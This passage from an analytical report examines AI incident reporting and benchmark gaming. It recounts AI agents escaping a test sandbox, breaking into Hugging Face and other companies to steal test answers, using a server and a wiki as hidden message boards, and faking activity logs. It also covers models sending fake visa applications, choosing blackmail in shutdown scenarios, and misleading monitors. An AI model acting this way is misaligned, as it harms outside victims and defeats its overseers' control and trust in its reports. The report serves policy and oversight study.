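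The audit of Tesla began with reports that the company did eventually file. It is not a finding of misconduct, and Tesla has made no admission like Cruise's. Late reports can still distort the measure, even if every report is eventually filed. If a company's reports arrive six months late, its latest six months will always look unusually safe, and regulators may miss a new fault until many more cars have it.

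#### Failures that are not crashes

The reports have led to repairs. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride replied that its rate of incidents per mile had fallen steadily. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because older software could make them change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride's reply may still have been accurate, since a falling average rate doesn't rule out a specific defect.

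Crash counts leave out some of the most worrying behaviour. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and that the company recalled thousands of vehicles after they drove through construction zones at speed. The Standing General Order does not require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, although this is a near miss. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the school district's buses, which had recorded at least 19 cases by late 2025.

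Insurance claims are another source that companies don't control, because the other people in a crash file many of them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo employees helped write the study, but they did not decide who filed a claim. The result is good evidence about ordinary collisions but weaker evidence about rare failures such as the one in San Francisco, and it doesn't rule out dangerous driving around school buses.

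NHTSA now plans to supplement the counts with tests. It wants to define the driving skills that an automated car must have and measure them objectively, and it aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. The plan, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, also calls for metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. Tests would not depend on what a company chooses to report, but a manufacturer that knows "with certainty" what it must pass can also design its cars around the test. The quoted phrase is from the agency's head, in a Bloomberg interview reprinted by Claims Journal.

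## Frontier AI incidents of 2026 and the definitions that left them out

Companies with self-driving cars have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. In the United States, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have had a comparable duty only since January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, but it defines the term narrowly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a California official later said that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

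### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

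Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The test environment had no internet connection except through an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. On July 28, OpenAI added that the more capable of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

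OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, traced the behaviour back to May:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet through the server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the server as a message board, and forbidden internet access |
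| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests, and agents regain internet access |
| July 11–12 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |

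The people in charge of the July repair did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. This fits Hochberg's model, in which an agent cheats on the tasks it is least likely to solve honestly. Most of the agents already had the correct answer from simpler cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

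Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

### The breach under the state definition

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with this definition soon after OpenAI's disclosure. It has four categories:

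| Category | What must have happened | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | Not met |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not met |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Not met |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

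SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's three elements.

#### Deception of the developer

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may only have been trying everything they could to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

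The evidence for deception later became stronger. Mission Local reported that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated within limits OpenAI had set and found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A faked log could mislead a developer who is monitoring the agents, which is close to what the definition describes.

#### An evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking within a closed environment. Their reading fits the words of the law better. It also makes practical sense, because a developer testing whether a model will deceive it should not have to file an emergency report each time the model does.

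#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena thought this element was the hardest to satisfy. The breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. It did show greater hacking ability, but most improvements in AI models increase the harm they could do if something went wrong.

There is a reasonable counterargument. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists conduct that could lead to such harm, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The breach involved both on a small scale. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But the definition gives no test for when a small incident demonstrates a larger risk.

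#### All three at once

A developer has to report under this category only if all three elements are met. Suppose its lawyers think each element has a 60% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that all three are met is then 0.6³, or about 22%. The lawyers could honestly advise that the company probably has no duty to report, even though they think each element is more likely met than not.

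A report would also supply some of the information needed to decide whether the event is reportable. Arnold and Llerena point out that it often takes further information to tell whether a model deceived its developer or whether the public faces a greater risk.

#### The state's answer

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings sixteen days after the hearing.

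In September 2025, legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some of the categories to actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several concessions, which also included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The committee does not specify which categories changed, so it is unclear from its list whether the earlier wording would have covered the breach. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it.

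Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law provides for an annual review of which models and developers it covers, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to decide separately to change what counts as an incident.

### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on a separate duty for high-risk systems. A developer therefore can't avoid reporting just because its model contributed indirectly, but the definition still requires that harm occur.

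The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the European deadlines and fines, which differ considerably from California's:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay". A code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
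| Unreleased models | Covered | Duties begin when a developer puts the model on the market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Hugging Face breach exposes different gaps in California's law and the European rules. California's law covers unreleased models, but this breach injured nobody and may not have met the test for deception. The European rules set a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but they may not apply here because the model mainly responsible was never on the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved, because OpenAI did not describe it as unreleased. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

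A European Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. That article is anonymous, so this is weak evidence. The Commission's power to fine these developers began on August 2.

OpenAI later filed a formal incident report with the Commission about a different case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the report met the standard of "without undue delay". No one has explained which duty the report was filed under. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether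 any of the deadlines applied.

OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it less risky to file in doubtful cases.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned that other developers might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

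The table shows who made each incident public and how long after the event. A dash means the accounts used here give no date for the event itself.

| Developer | Incident | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents use a package server as a message board, from May 12 | Developer, August 26 | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI | Agents take over a German wiki, in May | Outside researchers and press, early September | About 4 months |
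| OpenAI | Unreleased model escapes its test environment and posts to the code-sharing site GitHub | Developer, July 20 | – |
| OpenAI | Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 | Victim, July 16; developer, July 21 | 5 days; 10 days |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, in January | Developer, September | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | Three models break into three organisations' systems, from April | Developer, July 30 | Up to 4 months |
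| Anthropic | A model sends false visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Developer, October 9 | About 5 months; about 2 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents take unauthorised actions in UK government tests | Government tester, early August | – |
| Meta | Model enters another company's systems | Developer | – |
| Google | Models enter three companies' systems | Developer confirmed press reports | – |

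*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) mentions the GitHub incident. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government tests, in which an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

The Hugging Face breach became public fastest, and it is also the case in which the victim noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company had reached two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into, and that neither had detected the intrusion. In one of these cases, Claude had obtained several hundred rows of a company's production data. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports an incident only if staying silent is risky enough, and that risk is low when even the victim doesn't know about the incident.

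The delays also depend on when developers looked. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest had happened about three months before. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them.

Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover before OpenAI did, and the company confirmed it on September 5. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web, citing Reuters. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS.

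#### Anthropic's revised explanation

In its first report, in July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had instructions to capture a hidden piece of information in a simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. According to the report, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

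In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran this case from various points in the transcript. When they edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

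If SB 53 had applied, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been August 8, about a month before Anthropic published its reassessment, so a formal report would probably have contained the earlier explanation. The law allows a developer to amend its report but doesn't require it to. A regulator could therefore count the incidents correctly but be wrong about their cause, even if no one had misled it.

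In the September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, so the word "deceptive" in the state definition would almost certainly exclude the incidents from its deception category. Yet when Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitors missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model did not intend to deceive.

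#### The visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, one of its models had submitted 20 US visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

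The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was supposed to carry out tasks on randomly chosen websites. It also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description of the suspect, though the police website had given no such description. The tip was marked as spam. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that Anthropic found the tip only in late September, when it rechecked its tests, and that the police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

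Nineteen of the applications date from August, after Anthropic had begun its large search for break-ins. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported no other cases as severe as the four it described. That may still be correct, because filling in a public form is less serious than breaking into a company. But the assessment was not a complete list of unauthorised actions.

### What a count of zero would mean

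From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of aggregated, anonymised information on critical safety incidents. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. If the first annual report lists no incidents, developers could cite it as evidence that their models are safe.

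A zero count would be very weak evidence that a developer has few containment failures. Suppose that one in every 1,000 failures injures someone or otherwise meets the definition. A developer with 10 failures in a year would have a 99% chance of a zero count, and a developer with 200 would have an 82% chance. The first is only 1.2 times as likely to have a zero count, even though the second has twenty times as many failures.

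The incidents of 2026 do not show that anyone gamed the definition. OpenAI disclosed a breach that the state considered unreportable, and Anthropic searched for incidents and disclosed what it found. Opponents of SB 53 won a narrower definition, but there is no evidence that they wanted it to hide particular incidents, or that a developer arranged or described an incident to keep it outside the rule. The cases do show that a count of zero under this definition is not evidence of safety, because models can break into several organisations in a year without adding to the count.

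### Reasons for a narrow rule

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Companies of every kind have such incidents, and an office that prepares for disasters has reason to focus on the worst ones.

A very broad rule would also produce an unmanageable number of reports. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for possible signs of internet access, but closer review found only the same four incidents. A rule covering every attempt to cheat would have a similar problem, because METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

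Broad rules can also be unfair to careful developers, because companies that look harder for incidents tend to find more of them. A wider definition would increase this surveillance bias unless regulators accounted for how hard each company looks. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to overlook, so they are easier to compare between companies.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The Hugging Face breach supports their objection to the 15-day deadline, since OpenAI published its full findings 37 days after it connected its agents to the attack. The groups also warned that the confidential summaries of internal risk that developers must send the state could be valuable to criminals and foreign governments.

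These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they do not show that it should depend on death or injury. A rule covering any case in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have included the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four break-ins. It would have excluded the visa applications and nearly all of the 9.2 million flags. Each report also takes little work, because SB 53 asks for only a few basic details.

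Arnold and Llerena also object that a rule limited to mass harm would give the government little information it would not get anyway. If an AI system killed 50 people, officials would probably find out without a report. Among other reforms, they propose instead that reporting depend on whether an event changes what the government or public understands about the risk. That would capture more useful events, but it would also give developers another judgement to make in their own favour.

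### Demands for wider reporting

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

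This could be partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the need for extra staff and technology could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he added that the rules might still be needed. OpenAI had made much the same argument about competition in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. By August, OpenAI had already suffered bad publicity from its own breach, so it had less to lose from a wider rule than a developer with an undisclosed incident.

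As of mid-September, US federal law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that other laws apply in particular circumstances. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no such incident or leak results.

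CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported on October 4 that President Trump had announced a task force of that name. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The next day, the task force said that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and fix the problems, and called this a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported this. A week later the task force began work on a 120-day timetable, with the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

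The October 9 statement named no penalties and no means of enforcement. Other developers had seen Anthropic's disclosure bring national headlines and a federal order, but they could only guess at the penalty for not reporting. Two victims had not noticed a break-in, which suggests that a developer that fails to report one may be unlikely to be caught.

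## Published evaluation scores and training aimed at the test

Developers publish evaluation results with nearly every new model because good scores attract customers. Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. Validators rely on the same scores, but the scores can rise without any change in the model's abilities or behaviour.

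Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 100 of them. Luck then moves the score by about 5 points either way (one standard error, the typical size of a chance error). The developer can publish a score above 60 in at least five ways:

| Method | What happens in the example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The model remembers the answers to 25 problems and solves 60% of the other 75 | 70 |
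| Training on look-alike tasks | The model learns this benchmark's format and tricks, gaining 10 points here and none on other problems of the kind | 70 |
| Choosing the best of many variants | The developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the top score | 70 |
| Tuning the test setup | The model gets two independent attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt is enough | 84 |
| Reporting only favourable runs | The developer tests one model three times and publishes the best result | 64 |

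In each case the model really did get the published score, and some of these things can happen without anyone intending them.

### Test questions in the training data

People post benchmark questions and answers online, and these can accidentally end up in the text used to train models, which researchers call contamination. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that this had happened with several benchmarks.

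*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for signs of training on test questions in four Chinese base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions and a misspelling, "examble".

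The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. When Anthropic removed leaked answers and reran 11 problems for Claude Opus 4.6, the model still got 8 right. The check can also miss contamination because it counts only exact copies. A model may have learned from a paraphrase, or memorized an answer without reproducing the question.

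Contamination may also extend to the hidden rules that a grader applies. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for choirs, so the model may have guessed these. The overall pattern is harder to explain by guessing. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the study replicated, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

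### Rewriting a benchmark to see whether the score survives

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using the benchmark itself. Searching the training data for copied text won't detect this, so researchers change the tasks slightly and measure how far the score drops. For MaxxBench, researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

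The lower scores on the altered tasks are consistent with training aimed at the original tasks, but the altered tasks might be harder. A model that finished training before the originals existed would be a useful control. If it did equally well on both versions, that would suggest they are about equally difficult.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect of contamination on the ten leading entries for two benchmarks of software repair. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These drops are relative, so a score of 70% that falls by 11.8% becomes about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average drop was about 20% for easy problems and 40% for medium ones, which makes sense if models rely more on memory when they can't work out the answer.

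Some scores are inflated for reasons unrelated to training. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the problems in SWE-bench Verified but strengthened the automated tests that check answers. The scores of 14 leading models fell by 15 to 19 points because faulty repairs had passed the original tests. Even correct code may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the benchmark.

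The rankings help to distinguish these explanations. If a developer has aimed its training at a benchmark more than its competitors have, its model should lose more points than theirs when the benchmark changes. Stricter marking lowered all 14 scores by similar amounts, and no model moved more than two places. Removing leaked items lowered one base model's score by 17 points and another's by just over 1.

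### The best of 27 variants

For several years the best-known ranking of AI models was Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. New questions arrive every day, which should make the test harder to memorise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private versions at once and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for images.

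Picking the top score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's measured score equals the same true score plus a random error that follows a bell curve. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 47%

The best score will therefore be more than two standard errors too high almost half the time. Its average excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

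| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 21 points too high. A 21-point lead on the arena's scale means winning about 53% of votes.

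Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores differed only by statistical noise. That is correct, and this noise is why a developer can gain by choosing the higher score. Arena estimated that the boost would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model. If Arena averages old and new votes together, 2,000 new votes would reduce the boost to about 7 points, and 30,000 would reduce it to 1. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

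Arena was also right to criticise one of the paper's simulations, in which the size of the boost depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The paper gives the boost as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer test variants, while Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

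Private testing has a legitimate use, because variants usually differ in quality and a developer needs to find the best one. Singh and colleagues submitted two serious release candidates of another model, whose scores differed by 38 points. Some of that gap was probably a real difference in how much voters liked them. A developer could still find the best version without inflating the published score by choosing it on one set of votes and reporting its score from a fresh set. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Arena's first reply, which said that it publishes only the released model's score, did not address the selection problem.

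Developers can go further and use a different version of the model for each benchmark. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had done this and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This practice can inflate every score in the table, whereas a single version picked for a lucky score on one benchmark will have ordinary luck on the others.

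#### Training on the arena's questions

Testing many variants also gives a developer more of the arena's questions to learn from. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again in exactly the same form in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the arena:

| Share of arena data | Wins against a rival model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
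|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from the arena, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they look, because a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts. A better check would use new conversations from people who don't use the arena.

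### One model and two test setups

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, which can affect, for example, how much the model remembers between steps. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

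The difference comes mostly from memory. On the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous model at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
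|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had argued for the change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI's products use these settings, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what customers will get. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, thinks a minimal setup is fairer for comparing companies, and now reports both results with labels.

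This tuning is done openly, and it would be unfair to call it cheating, but readers can still be misled if they see only one of the numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", the best of the six results on the adapted setup. Someone who compared GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would conclude that the newer model had gained 37 points, but it gained less than 8 on the standard setup.

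On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead be tempted to seek a low score. It could, for example, run a hacking test with poor memory and little reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% or 99.9% on the same games depending on the settings, with no change to the model. A validator needs to know the setup behind a reassuring score and should ask for a result with the best setup an attacker could plausibly build.

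### Safety scores that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

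The correlation is sometimes harmless. A model that knows more medicine may give safer medical advice, and patients benefit even if safety work played no part. But the correlation matters a lot for catastrophic risk, because a more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it acts against its operators. One way to correct for this is to compare a model with others of similar ability. If such models usually score 80 on a safety benchmark and a new one scores 82, only 2 points could reflect better safety work.

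### Training on scenarios like the alignment test

More recent evidence concerns training that resembles the safety test. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its Claude models.

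They began by training against the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, and the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did not take the bait. They then measured how often the model still misbehaved, averaging over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
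|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the bad action avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar scenarios nearly eliminated the bad behaviour on these tests, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits that the researchers had held back. They warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The advice data worked better, although its examples look quite different from the tests because the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on this data also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's alignment audit.

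The audit result matters more than the 1% on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of training data on the same few scenarios, so selection could explain some of the best set's advantage on them, as with Meta's 27 variants. But Anthropic ran the audit itself, and an outside evaluator might have looked for different problems.

Anthropic says it trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. An extract quoted by Willison shows that Anthropic left the full results for these scenarios out of Haiku 4.5's system card, the document that reports its test results, because the model's responses often identified the scenarios as tests. This avoided publishing a misleadingly good number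 but left readers with one less measure of the model's behaviour.

### When fixing a failure also spoils the test

A developer that discovers its model will blackmail people should act on it, usually by retraining the model. Training against a known failure can make a model safer or game the measure, depending partly on how much the test was meant to cover. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a particular trick for getting past a model's refusals. But they regard blackmail in a fictional office as a symptom of a much broader failure, so training away the blackmail could leave most of the problem in place.

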